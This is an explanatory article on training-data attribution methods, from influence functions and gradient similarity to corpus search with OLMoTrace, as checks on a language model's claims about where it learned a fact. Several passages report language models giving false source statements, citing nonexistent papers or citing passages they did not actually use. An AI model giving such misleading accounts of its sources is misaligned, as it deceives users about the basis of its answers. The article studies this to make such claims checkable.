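# Training-data attribution as a check on where a language model says it learned a fact

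## What would it take to check a model's account of where it learned something?

Training-data attribution links a model's output to particular items in the data its developers trained it on. For a large language model, a program that writes by predicting one word after another, those items are mostly documents such as web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) dates the current wave of methods from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). Researchers have mostly wanted these methods for debugging models or working out who deserves payment for the data. The methods also look like a way to check the accounts chatbots readily give of where they learned a fact.

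Suppose a user asks for Marie Curie's birthplace and the model answers "Warsaw". The user asks how it knows, and it adds: "I know this from Wikipedia." That addition is a source statement. It is only five words long, and it may contain four separate claims:

1. Wikipedia's article on Curie was in the training data.
2. The article gives Warsaw as her birthplace, or says something that entails it.
3. Training on the article helped cause the answer.
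4. The model has access to that history, so that the words "from Wikipedia" come from some trace the article left and not from a guess.

Anyone who can read the training data can check whether the article is there and what it states. To establish whether the article helped cause the answer, we would need to know how the model would have answered if it had been trained without the article. Whether the model has access to where it learned the fact depends on what happens inside it while it produces the source statement.

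A model may be unable to recall a fact even if an article containing it was in the training corpus. Many modern training corpora include Wikipedia, yet according to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters could recall only about half of the entities sampled from it. A document on the right subject may also not contain the fact. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test collection of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and added "anti-documents" to it. These keep an article's topic, entity name, style and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer a question, so a source statement that named one would be plausible but wrong.

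### Why a model keeps no record of its sources

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of its development. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the next token is "Warsaw" and the model gave it a 25% probability, the loss is 1.39; at 50%, it is 0.69. The gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly alter the loss on an example. The training algorithm changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

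A document survives in the model only as its share of those small steps, which are added into the same parameters as the steps from every other document. The training procedure doesn't record which text changed which parameter. Researchers have inserted fictional facts during pretraining and tracked their probabilities. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes the result as knowledge that builds up through many tiny updates, which decay unless the fact appears again. So if a model holds a fact firmly, it probably learned it from many documents.

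A model can also store a sentence without being able to use it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) pretrained models on synthetic biographies, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on a narrower task) on questions about only some of the people, such as their birth city. The models struggled with the same questions about everyone else, regardless of model size or training time. When the questions about some people were mixed into pretraining, the models could answer them for the rest. The biographies were in the data both times, but the text mixed in with them changed, so that text arguably helped cause the answers too.

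Researchers treat a model's feed-forward layers as associative memories and can locate and edit single associations there, as *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) recounts. But finding where the link between "Curie" and "Warsaw" is stored does not show where the model learned it, so this work does not recover the missing record. Often the model never received the source's name. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of pretraining on news with its metadata kept, points out that reducing a corpus to plain text removes web addresses, and with them the identity of the outlet. The model can then learn who published a page only if the page's own text names the publisher. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned, and attributes this to standard pretraining, which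 makes no provision for citing.

A model can still produce a good source statement, because sources are easy to guess. A basic biographical fact about a famous scientist is very likely to be in Wikipedia, and a person who had never read the article could say so. Khalifa and colleagues faced this problem when they trained models to cite documents by an identifier. If a model can infer the identifier from the question, a correct citation isn't evidence that it learned which document the fact came from. They built identifiers from the first three letters of the surnames in each document, then spread each person's facts over several documents and let different people share surnames, so that a name in the question would not be enough to identify the document.

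Models also cite sources that don't exist or don't support their answers. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) had GPT-4.1 list computer-science papers in a format that didn't allow "I don't know", and the model filled gaps with plausible papers that do not exist. It was more accurate for papers that are cited more often. *Cited but Unused* (2026) gave models questions and passages to answer them with, after replacing the original answer in every passage. A model that still gave the original answer had to be drawing on memory, and any passage it cited stated something else. The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited passages for 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as when they used the passages.

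So a source statement can be true in its first three claims and still be a lucky guess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) addresses the general problem of distinguishing a plausible confabulation from real access to an internal state. In a restricted setting that involved learned preferences rather than sources, it found that models with accurate self-reports used more similar internal computation for making a decision and for reporting on it. A search through documents could not supply this evidence, because it comes from inside the network.

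### Support and influence

Two relations between a document and an answer need separate names. A document supports a claim if its text states or entails the claim. Its influence is the effect that training on it had on the model's tendency to give the answer. Many papers use "attribution" for both, and Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, wrote formal definitions to separate them. (Their "corroborative" is support, their "contributive" influence.)

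Whether a document supports an answer doesn't depend on which model gave the answer or whether that model had seen the document. Worledge and colleagues allow stricter and looser tests of support: the document can contain the answer word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. The loosest test is the most useful, but it is also the hardest to apply because people bring different background knowledge to it. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that has learned that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. A text saying he was born in Honolulu would support this, but only for a reader who knows that Honolulu is in Hawaii.

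A document's influence is the difference between the real model and one trained on everything except that document. Koh and Liang define it for a single training example, as the change in the model's predictions if that example had never been there. This is called the leave-one-out effect. It can be measured as a change in loss, which is what nearly all existing methods estimate, or as a change in what the model says. Worledge and colleagues illustrate the second measure with a model that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model would answer "3,475,000 meters" without the document, the document did not contribute, because the content is the same. If it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document did contribute. The second measure is better for checking a source statement, which is about the content of an answer, because the loss can change while every word stays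 the same.

Nobody can answer the leave-one-out question directly for a large model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a web corpus of 365 million passages. Retraining it without each passage in turn would take 365 million more training runs.

Even the exact leave-one-out effect could mislead. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists two weaknesses found in earlier work: the effect is very sensitive to chance in retraining, and it tends to miss the influence documents have as a group. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that dozens of differently worded articles may state Curie's birthplace. If there are forty, deleting any one leaves thirty-nine that teach the fact just as well,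 so each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, even though the model may not know the answer if all forty are deleted. On a strict leave-one-out reading, a model's claim that it learned the fact from Wikipedia could therefore be false, and so could the same claim about any other page, though the model clearly learned the fact from somewhere.

The forty pages show support without influence. A page that calls Curie a Polish physicist and names no city would do the reverse, because it would push the model towards Polish cities, and Warsaw is the most likely of them. Chang and colleagues found real cases of influence without support among the passages that their method scored as most influential. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage said only that he came from Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. For a question about where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye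 had died, the top passage was about a California professor who shares his first name. These influences were estimated rather than measured by retraining the model, but they are plausible, and no reader would accept the professor's biography as a source for where Shumye died. A later section covers measurements of how often influence and support diverge.

### Two families of method

Gradient-based methods estimate a training document's influence on an answer by comparing the gradient of the loss on each. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the document would also have made the answer more likely, so the document gets a high score. Influence functions, the best-known of these methods, add a correction for the curvature of the loss, which the next section explains. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues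 (2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters and asked what would change if a given text were added to the training data. They found that influence was spread over many texts, which is a problem for any source statement that names just one.

Search-based methods look for documents that resemble the answer. The simplest count shared words, while some compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning. These methods are suited to finding documents that support an answer, since they retrieve text without estimating how training on it affected the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a system that retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are closest to an output, and describes it as "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

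Deng and colleagues also list approaches that train many models on different subsets of the data and compare them. Chang and colleagues set these aside for pretraining because even one run is expensive.

The standard word-matching method is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still the baseline in almost every comparison. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. In one common version, with a million documents, a word that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7. So for the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", a page gets almost all its score from "Curie" and "Warsaw" and very little from "was" and "in". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and BM25 lowers the scores of long documents because they have more words to match. BM25 doesn't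 use the model at all, so it would return the same list for a model that answered correctly and for one that had not been trained on any of the pages.

### How to score a ranked list

Both families rank documents, and the benchmarks score the rankings in the same few ways. Researchers call the task fact tracing, following Akyürek and colleagues, who defined it as identifying the training examples that taught a model a given fact. The top-ranked documents are called proponents.

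Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over queries, of one divided by the rank of the first correct document. Any later correct documents are ignored. If the first correct documents for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. The first query contributes more to this average than the other two combined.

Recall@k asks how often correct documents appear among the top k, and here papers differ. Chang and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, count a query as a success if any one correct document is there. Yu and colleagues count the share of all the correct documents that the method found. The gap between these can be large. Suppose each of the three queries has ten correct documents in the corpus:

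| Query | Rank of first correct document | One divided by rank | Any correct in top 10? | Correct documents in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | yes | 6 of 10 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | yes | 2 of 10 |
| C | 10 | 0.10 | yes | 1 of 10 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 100% | 30% |

The same output can have a Recall@10 of 100% or 30%, depending on how strictly recall is counted. For checking a source statement, the lenient count is enough to show whether some supporting document exists, but not whether a particular article was among the documents that mattered.

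The results depend on which documents count as correct. On their web corpus, Chang and colleagues had a second model judge whether a passage entails the fact, so MRR and recall there measure support and do not directly measure influence. Akyürek and colleagues tried to capture both by picking facts that a model did not yet know, fine-tuning it on sentences stating them, and counting those sentences as the correct documents. With some caveats, the sentences that support a fact are then also where the model learned it. In ordinary pretraining, a passage that supports a fact is not necessarily where the model learned it.

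### An early proposal, and what ground truth would demand

The idea of comparing attribution results with a model's statements about itself goes back at least to Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*. They asked whether a system's reports of pain, desire or consciousness could ever count as evidence. They thought that such reports from current models could not, since a model may be imitating what people write. To address this, they proposed training models on questions about themselves that have checkable answers, in the hope that accurate self-description would carry over to harder questions.

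Perez and Long's plan uses training-data attribution in two ways. The first is to answer one of their proposed training questions, "Which text in the training data most influenced your answer to question Q?", for which they cite influence functions. The second is to diagnose why a model makes a given self-report. Tracing a report of pain mainly to science fiction about AIs would undermine the report, while tracing it to the training in self-description, which contained nothing about pain, would count in its favour. Perez and Long ran no experiment, and they conceded that the true answers to questions about a model's internal processes are hard to obtain.

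Their diagnosis suggests that the Curie case has two outputs to trace, "Warsaw" and "I know this from Wikipedia", which may have quite different origins. If the second traced back to thousands of conversations in which people credit Wikipedia for all sorts of facts, that would count against the claim of access, even if the model did learn the answer from Wikipedia's article.

To serve as ground truth for a source statement, an attribution result would have to meet three requirements. The first is that it must be independent of the statement. An investigator who looks in Wikipedia because the model named Wikipedia will probably find the fact there, but this shows only that the article supports the fact. The search has to cover other candidate sources too. The two uses that Perez and Long propose also conflict here, because a model trained to reproduce influence scores will tend to agree with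 them, including their errors, so the agreement doesn't confirm that the model's statement is correct.

The check must have known error rates, both for missing the right documents and for ranking the wrong ones highly. Even judging whether a passage supports a fact is error-prone. When Chang and colleagues checked their entailment model by hand, 13% of the passages it had marked as supporting did not support the fact, and 11% of those it had rejected did. Error rates for influence are harder to measure, because that requires retraining the model, which the methods are designed to avoid. Sindlinger and colleagues could retrain only because their models were small.

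Finally, the check requires access to all the text the model trained on, including fine-tuning data, with enough of the original metadata to tell a Wikipedia article from a copy of it on another site. Searching only part of this corpus can find a supporting document but can't show that none exists. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, even though they worked at the company that had trained the models, and thought they had probably missed texts more influential than the ones they reported.

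## How do influence functions estimate which training documents shaped an answer?

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining, by considering a small change in a document's weight instead of its deletion. The weight sets how much the document's loss counts in training. It starts at 1, and setting it to 0 deletes the document. An influence function gives the rate at which the loss on a query changes as the weight begins to move from 1. We estimate the effect of a full deletion by assuming that this rate stays the same all the way to 0. Frank Hampel introduced the method in robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning.

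### Deriving the formula

The query q is an answer whose origin we want to know, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". The training document is z, the model's parameters are θ, and the loss on an example is L. In theory, training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over all N training examples. Grosse et al. and Sindlinger et al. both give the three-step derivation.

1. Upweight one example. Add ε × L(z, θ) to the average loss, where ε is a small number. The best parameters now depend on ε. Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/N cancels the document's share of the average, which removes it.

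2. Find the shift in the parameters. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient on z must equal zero, and this must stay true as ε changes. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

   H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves around θ*.

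3. Carry the shift to the query. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the shift:

   dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Multiplying by −1/N gives the estimate for removing the document:

change in query loss ≈ (1/N) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The training gradient, ∇L(z), describes how strongly training on the document changes each parameter. It tends to be large when the model predicts the document's text badly. The query gradient, ∇L(q), describes how sensitive the answer is to each parameter. A document can have a large effect on the model and still score zero if it changes only parameters that the answer doesn't depend on.

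The inverse Hessian converts a document's gradient into the resulting change in the model's parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query's gradient is 1 on both. Document A has a gradient of 10 on the first parameter and 0 on the second, while document B has 0 and 1. If we ignore curvature, A scores 10 and B scores 1. Dividing by the curvature reduces A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 1, so B ranks first. The first parameter's high curvature means that even a small change to it would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data, so A's large gradient hardly moves it.

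Grosse and colleagues multiply the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with each training document's gradient. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) This order saves a lot of work because they do the compute-heavy Hessian calculation once per query instead of once per document.

### A worked example

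We can fit a model with one parameter θ to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 12 using the loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 6. The gradient on an example x is θ − x, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

The gradient for 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, so the rate of shift is −1 × (−6) = 6. Multiplying this rate by −1/4 to remove 12 gives an estimated shift of −1.5, from 6 to 4.5. Retraining on 2, 4 and 6 gives a mean of 4, so the true shift is −2.

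Now add a query at 3. Its gradient is 6 − 3 = 3, so the estimated change in its loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. Its loss really falls from ½(3)² = 4.5 to ½(1)² = 0.5, a change of −4.0. The same calculation for each of the four numbers gives:

| Number removed | Gradient | Estimated shift in θ | True shift | Estimated change in query loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +1.00 | +1.33 | +3.0 | +4.89 |
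| 4 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.5 | +2.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −4.5 | −4.00 |

The estimates rank the four numbers correctly but get the sizes wrong, for two reasons. First, each number supplies a quarter of the total curvature, and the formula ignores that removing a number also removes its quarter. For the removal of 12, dividing the estimated shift of −1.5 by the remaining three quarters gives the true shift of −2. With a million numbers, this correction would be negligible. Second, the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line with a slope of 3, but the loss is a curve that flattens as θ approaches 3. A straight line would turn the true shift of −2 into a loss change of −6. The two errors partly cancel for the removal of 12, but they add up for 2 and 4.

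The numbers 2 and 4 are equally close to the query, but 2 has twice the estimated influence because the model fits it worse, so 2 changes the model more. The number 6 has no influence because the model already fits it perfectly. Influence therefore depends on how well the model fits a document, not just on how much the document resembles the query.

### Which sign means "helped"?

Removing 12 lowers the loss on the query, so training on 12 had made the model worse at it. Removing 2 raises the loss, so training on 2 had helped. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls an example a proponent if training on it lowers the query's loss and an opponent if training on it raises the loss.

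Papers differ on whether proponents or opponents get the positive score. Sindlinger and colleagues use the formula for removal, which has no minus sign, so proponents score above zero. They point out that Koh and Liang instead report the rate for upweighting, which has a minus sign and gives proponents negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) starts from the upweighting rate but reverses its sign, which also makes proponents positive. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, describe the influence function as the effect of upweighting but print it without the minus sign. The sign flips again if a paper measures the answer's probability instead of its loss. Readers of a list of "most influential" documents need to know which convention it follows, because the wrong one would present the strongest opponents as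 the sources of the answer. From here on, a positive score means a proponent.

### What the derivation assumes

Fitting a mean is an easy case because θ has one best value and we can find it exactly. The derivation assumes that training has converged, because it starts from a gradient of zero. It also assumes that the Hessian is positive definite, so the loss curves upward in every direction, and that the change in weight is small enough for a straight line to approximate its effect.

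Large language models don't meet these assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and to avoid overfitting. These models also have so many parameters that many settings fit the data about equally well, so the loss has almost no curvature in some directions. The formula divides by the curvature, so a curvature of 0.001 multiplies a document's pull in that direction by 1,000. In other directions the loss curves downward, and the formula moves the parameters the wrong way.

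Removing a single page is a small change, but a source statement may concern a fact that many pages repeat. If each of the forty pages on Curie's birthplace scores close to zero, the scores add up to very little, even though deleting all forty might keep the model from learning the fact.

The usual repair replaces the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature. It then adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that none is zero. Grosse and colleagues use this repair and acknowledge that it changes what the formula estimates. The repaired formula estimates how the finished model's parameters would move if the document counted slightly more, with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs or moving far from the current parameters. It no longer estimates what would have happened if training had run without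 the document, so it bears only indirectly on whether the model would know Curie's birthplace if it had never read a particular article. A later section covers how much this reduces reliability.

### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by using an iterative method that only needs to multiply the Hessian by a vector. According to Grosse and colleagues, each iteration takes at least as much computation as calculating a gradient, and an accurate answer often takes thousands of iterations. Methods for large models approximate the Hessian or leave it out.

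#### No curvature: TracIn and gradient similarity

TracIn, a method by Garima and colleagues, adds up the small changes in the query's loss each time training uses document z. If training uses one example at a time, the totals for all the training documents sum to exactly the amount by which the query's loss fell between the start and the end of training.

Measuring these changes directly would mean knowing the query before training began. Garima and colleagues therefore estimate each one as the learning rate (the size of the training step) times the dot product of the two gradients. They also replace the individual steps with a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

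TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of: learning rate × ∇L(q) · ∇L(z).

This method applies the influence formula, without the Hessian, at several points in training. Unlike a leave-one-out estimate, it gives duplicates some credit. Each of the forty Curie pages gets a score for what it contributed when the model trained on it, though pages that came after the model had learned the fact score lower.

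The choice of checkpoints affects the scores. Once the loss has levelled off, the gradients are small and carry less information. In a test on a small digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did.

Garima and colleagues also note that the checkpoint formula can score a document that was never in the training data, because it only needs the document's gradient. The score then estimates the effect the document would have had. Influence functions can also score such documents, so a high score for Wikipedia's article on Curie is not evidence that the model trained on it.

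Gradient similarity is simpler still and uses only the final model. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two versions. GradDot is the dot product of the two gradients. GradCos first scales both gradients to length 1, because a few outlier examples have very large gradients and would otherwise look influential for everything.

#### Random projection: TRAK

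Park and colleagues treat the model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression, a well-understood statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, in which each example's input is its gradient.

Each of these gradients still has one entry per parameter, so TRAK shortens it by multiplying it by a random matrix. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that such a projection approximately preserves dot products with high probability, and dot products are all the method needs. TRAK replaces the Hessian with the autocorrelation matrix of the shortened gradients, which describes how large they tend to be in each direction and how their components vary together. Directions in which many training examples have large gradients get less weight, much as high-curvature directions do in the original formula.

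The score is also multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gave the training example's correct answer, so examples the model has already mastered count for less. Park and colleagues start from a formula that includes the correction for lost curvature, which turned −1.5 into −2 in the worked example, but they drop the correction because it made little difference in their tests. Finally, they average the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data and set the smallest scores to zero because these are probably noise.

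#### Kronecker factors: EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues stay closer to the real curvature. Their approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent, which breaks the huge matrix into one block per layer. But a block is still too big. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its block has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

For a single token, however, each entry in the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of one input to the layer and one error signal coming back from its output. If the inputs and error signals are statistically independent, the full block is the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs (4,096 × 4,096) and one for the error signals (16,384 × 16,384). A Kronecker product multiplies the whole of one matrix by each entry of the other. Inverting the two smaller matrices is enough to invert the block.

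Independence is only an approximation. The "E" in EK-FAC stands for a correction that keeps the directions found by assuming independence but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. Sindlinger and colleagues found that sentence rankings were almost identical with and without this correction, and used K-FAC, which takes less compute.

EK-FAC estimates curvature from gradients on tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, which for language models gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian, while TRAK calculates its gradients on the actual training data. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that matrices built from observed data only loosely approximate the true curvature.

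#### Several corrections at once: TrackStar

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus. It starts with the gradient of the loss on each passage. For the query, it uses only the loss on the answer, which is "Warsaw" in the Curie example. It then applies four corrections, each for a particular problem.

1. Divide each entry of the gradient by its typical size. A few parameters have unusually large gradients and would otherwise dominate every score. The optimizer, the algorithm that sets the size of each training step, already keeps a running estimate of the squared gradient for each parameter (its second moment), so TrackStar divides by the square root of that. This has to happen before the projection, which blends the parameters together.

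2. Project the gradient down to 65,536 numbers. A full gradient from the largest model has billions of entries, too many to store for every passage. TrackStar groups the layers into 16 blocks and compresses each to a 64 × 64 grid. Each passage needs compressing only once, and every later query can reuse the result.

3. Correct for curvature with a task-specific matrix. When Chang and colleagues used an autocorrelation matrix built only from pretraining gradients, as TRAK does, many top passages merely resembled the template of the question. A passage full of phrases like "died in the city of" would score well for anyone's place of death. They therefore mixed in a second matrix built from the gradients of the queries, which reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 strongest components that the queries have in common.

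4. Scale every gradient to length 1. Long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise appear near the top for many unrelated queries.

The TrackStar score is the dot product of the two corrected gradients. Because of the scaling, it always lies between −1 and 1, so it ranks passages but doesn't estimate how much the answer's loss would change. A passage that affects this answer and little else can outrank one that affects the answer more but also changes much of what the model does. This is reasonable when looking for the source of a specific fact, but it differs from ranking passages by their leave-one-out effect. Papers also vary the method. Sindlinger and colleagues, for instance, leave out the optimizer correction, so their "TrackStar" results are for a slightly different method.

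### Unrolling the training run

Apart from TracIn, these methods usually examine a model only after training, and they ignore when a document appeared and whether the model went through pretraining and then fine-tuning. Unrolling methods follow the training run. Each training step computes new parameters from the current ones and a batch of examples, so differentiating through the steps shows how a small change in one document's weight would affect the final model. This doesn't require convergence or a positive-definite Hessian, but it does require the model's state at every step. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

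Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. It estimates both from saved checkpoints (six in their experiments), using EK-FAC for the curvature. Along a direction with curvature σ, an influence function multiplies a document's gradient by 1/σ. Within a single segment, SOURCE multiplies it by (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ, where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps in the segment.

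Suppose that η × K = 1. For a curvature of 100, both methods multiply the pull by about 0.01. For a curvature of 0.01, the influence function multiplies it by 100, but SOURCE multiplies it by only about 1 because training ended long before the parameter could move that far. Damping the influence function by adding 1 to the curvature has nearly the same effect, since the multiplier becomes 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Bae and colleagues therefore describe influence functions as approximately the special case of SOURCE with one segment.

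With more segments, SOURCE also accounts for forgetting, because each later segment shrinks the effect of an earlier document, especially in directions of high curvature. In principle, this lets an investigator follow a Wikipedia article's effect from pretraining through the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data always produces the same model. Its scores then describe how this particular model would have differed, while most methods describe the average of many models trained the same way. MAGIC's scores are more relevant to a source statement, which is also about one particular model.

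MAGIC starts from the query's loss at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how much each example in the batch contributed to that loss through the update, then passes the remaining sensitivity back to the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on imitation learning that uses MAGIC, explains that storing every intermediate model would take too much space, so the algorithm saves some checkpoints and reruns stretches of training to rebuild the rest.

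Even with an exact derivative, the prediction is approximate because it treats a full removal as a small change. MAGIC would therefore make the same error in the worked example, predicting a shift of −1.5 for the removal of 12. Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were almost perfect when they removed a random 1% of the training data, and got worse as they removed more.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes to the data weights change the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to begin the analysis after a few hundred steps, but then the documents used in those steps get no scores. Each query also needs its own pass back through training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026) use fewer passes by running each one on a weighted combination of queries and estimating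 the individual scores from the results. The largest language model they tried had 92 million parameters.

### Running the calculation in reverse

The influence formula is symmetric, so exchanging the query and the training document leaves the score unchanged. This suggests training the finished model a little on its own answer and seeing which training documents' losses change. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) does this in both directions with a method called DABGO. The method makes two new models from the trained one, the first by taking ten steps that make the answer more likely and the second by taking ten that make it less likely. It scales each step so that parameters important to the training data move less, a rough substitute for the inverse Hessian. A document's score is the absolute difference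 between its losses under the two new models, so scoring it requires no further gradients. Berdoz and colleagues have tried the method only on small GPT-2-style models.

In the worked example, θ can be moved from 6 to 5.9, towards the query at 3, or to 6.1, away from it. The losses of the two resulting models differ by 1.2 on 12, 0.8 on 2, 0.4 on 4 and 0 on 6. The method works because these differences are in the same proportions as the influence estimates of 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0. But DABGO discards the sign, so it ranks 12 first even though training on 12 made the model worse at the query. This is a drawback for checking a source statement, because a page that pushed the model away from "Warsaw" could rank above the page that taught it that answer.

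## What can be learned by searching the whole training corpus for the answer's words?

Searching the training data for the answer's own words is a simpler check than any gradient method. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released a tool that does this for its OLMo models, whose training data is public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool as the first system to trace a model's outputs to trillions of tokens of training data in real time. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens), including the fine-tuning data.

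### A sorted index

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, a kind of sorted index that Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, had built for corpora of this size. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end. Suppose the whole corpus is "born in Warsaw and died in Passy". It has seven suffixes, one for each word, and in alphabetical order they are:

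1. and died in Passy
2. born in Warsaw and died in Passy
3. died in Passy
4. in Passy
5. in Warsaw and died in Passy
6. Passy
7. Warsaw and died in Passy

The index stores only the starting position of each suffix, in this order. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, as with the two suffixes that begin with "in". A search can start in the middle of the list and discard half of what remains at each step, so it takes only about 40 steps even with trillions of tokens.

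A failed search still finds the longest partial match. The phrase "in Warsaw in 1867" does not occur in this corpus, but it would sort between suffixes 5 and 6. The longest partial match must be with one of those two neighbours, in this case "in Warsaw". A single search from each position in a response therefore finds the longest span starting there that occurs in the corpus.

### From a response to a list of documents

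OLMoTrace has five steps.

1. Find the longest spans of the response that occur word for word in the corpus. A span cannot continue past the end of a sentence or line, or start or end in the middle of a word. OLMoTrace drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
2. Keep the rarest spans. Each span's score is the product of its tokens' frequencies in the training data, so long spans and spans with unusual words get the lowest scores. OLMoTrace keeps the lowest-scoring spans, one for every 20 tokens of the response.
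3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each span. If there are more than ten, OLMoTrace picks ten at random.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, the word-matching formula, with the user's prompt and the response together as the query.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and the three steps together took 4.46 seconds per response.

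### Splitting a sentence into spans

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and went on to become one of the most important scientists of all time." The table shows how this sentence might split into spans. Each word counts as one token, and the frequencies are invented but plausible, from one in ten for "the" to one in a million for "Curie".

| Longest matching span | Words | Product of frequencies | Content |
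|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 | 8 | 10⁻³² | States the fact |
| and went on to become one of the most important | 10 | 10⁻²⁷ | Stock phrase |
| one of the most important scientists of all time | 9 | 10⁻²⁵ | Stock phrase |
| in 1867 and went on to | 6 | 10⁻¹⁸ | A date and a stock phrase |

The longest span is a stock phrase that could appear in anyone's biography. Ranking by rarity puts the span about Curie first. Liu, Blanton and colleagues originally ranked spans by length. When they switched to rarity, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 49% to 53%, as judged by GPT-4o.

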